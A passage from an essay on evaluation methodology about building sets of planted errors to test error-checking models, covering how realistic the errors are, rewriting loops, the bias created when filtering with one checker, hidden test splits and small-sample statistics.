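The researchers' ratings of how authentic the errors seemed did differ, averaging 4.27 for the model's programs and only 3.78 for the students' on a scale of 1 to 5. The model mostly wrote tidy examples of familiar mistakes. Faulty conditions and errors at the boundaries of a range, such as a loop that runs once too often, made up 68% of its errors but only 37% of the students'. Of the students' errors, 28% fitted none of the named types, compared with 7% of the model's. Some of these student programs contained several mistakes or took the wrong approach altogether.

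This difference arose partly because the instructions asked for exactly one logical error per program. But it shows that each trap can look natural while the collection as a whole does not. Testers therefore have to compare the mix of planted errors with the mix of naturally occurring errors, even if nobody can pick out any individual trap.

### Rewriting traps until they read naturally

Repeated rewriting can make a trap less conspicuous, but it may also remove the error. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used repeated rewriting to build SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions with an impossible or self-defeating premise. These traps are in the questions rather than the responses, but the method could work for both. In the paper's title example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking, which would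 leave the car at home.

Language models check that each candidate question's premise is still impossible, that nobody could give a useful answer while ignoring the premise, and that the question sounds like something a person would ask. If it sounds artificial, another model rewrites it. After every rewrite, the loop checks that the impossible premise and the distracting numbers are still there. It discards any version that fails.

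Evidence on whether rewriting makes errors more realistic is mixed. Keramati and colleagues measured how many structural changes separated each model-written program from the most similar student program. Up to four rounds of criticism and rewriting reduced the average from 22 to 16 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 40 to 16 for Grok Code Fast 1, but increased it from 34 to 50 for GPT-4o. All five models' errors were also less like the students' on problems where students had struggled more. Rewriting that works for one model and one kind of task therefore needs to be checked again when either changes.

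### Hard traps and the checker that selected them

Testers often want to remove easy traps, because if every checker catches every trap, as happened with the first version of Litvak's test, the results can't show which checker is better. They commonly run a checker on the traps and keep only those it misses, but this biases the test against that checker.

Suppose checkers A and B each catch 60 of 100 traps, and their misses are independent. Testers keep only the 40 traps that A missed. If A gives the same verdicts again, it catches none of them, while B catches about 24 (60%). The test ranks B far ahead, even though the two are equally good. If their misses had a correlation of 0.31, as in Song's comparison of two reviewers, B would catch about 17 of the 40 (41%). The filter would then understate both checkers' catch rates, A's much more than B's.

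SaliTrap uses this kind of selection. It tests each question on one strong reasoning model, keeps natural-sounding questions that the model fails, and rewrites those it handles correctly to hide the trap better. The final selection also favours questions that cause more serious failures. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions, and eight avoided it in fewer than 30%. The researchers say they designed the set to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use. A ranking of the models could also be unfair to any that resemble the one used for selection.

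Filtering is still a good way to find errors that a developer should work on, but the filtered traps are a poor basis for estimating a detection rate or comparing checkers. The simplest remedy is to keep every valid trap, record how hard each one is, and report results for both the full set and the hard subset. *SciReview* used several leading models to separate its errors into a baseline tier and a challenging tier, so that an error's difficulty didn't depend on one model's weaknesses.

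Several checkers can also grade the difficulty of traps for one another. With four checkers, a trap's difficulty for checker A would be the number of misses by B, C and D, so A's own verdict would not affect which traps it faces. The traps should also come from several generators, such as two or three models, a rule-based program and a few human writers. Testers can then report results for each combination of generator and checker. If a checker does unusually badly on traps from one generator, its overall rate depends heavily on how many of those traps the test contains.

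Using more checkers reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because keeping only the traps that every checker misses selects for the checkers' shared weaknesses and for faulty traps. A person should read those traps before adding them to the hardest group. Expected difficulty can't replace these measurements, since reviewers in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues caught some supposedly subtle errors more often than clear ones.

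### A hidden set that includes natural errors

Developers who see the traps will improve their pipeline on those traps, perhaps without improving it elsewhere. In an extreme case, the models trained by Wu, Kapur and colleagues did well on new planted errors but were weak on natural ones, so a hidden set of traps from the same program wouldn't have revealed the weakness. The hidden set needs both natural errors and traps from a generator that developers haven't seen.

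Testers should also split the material into public and hidden parts by source document. SaliTrap keeps up to five versions of each scenario, so its 1,145 questions come from at least 229 scenarios. A random split would put versions of the same scenario in both parts. Using recent sources also helps protect against checkers that have memorized the original text. For this reason, Taşaltı and colleagues included problems from a Turkish mathematics olympiad that took place after the release of every model they used.

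In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI had people insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then used this code to train models that criticise code. It tested these critics on both planted and natural bugs, and on the natural ones people usually preferred the critics' comments to those of human reviewers. Training on planted errors can therefore help with natural ones, although OpenAI also trained on people's ratings of the criticism, which the arithmetic experiment did not use.

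Natural errors are scarce, so comparisons based on them are often imprecise. Han and colleagues found that models caught more planted errors when they reviewed three actions at once instead of one. When the researchers repeated the comparison with natural errors, the detection rate rose by 9.7 percentage points in 31 pairs (95% interval −3.2 to 25.8) and by 7.1 points in a separate sample of 99 pairs (−1.0 to 15.2). Both increases match the direction of the planted-error result, but both intervals include zero, so the extra actions may have made no difference. The interval around an estimate of 7.1 points would have excluded zero with roughly 130 pairs.
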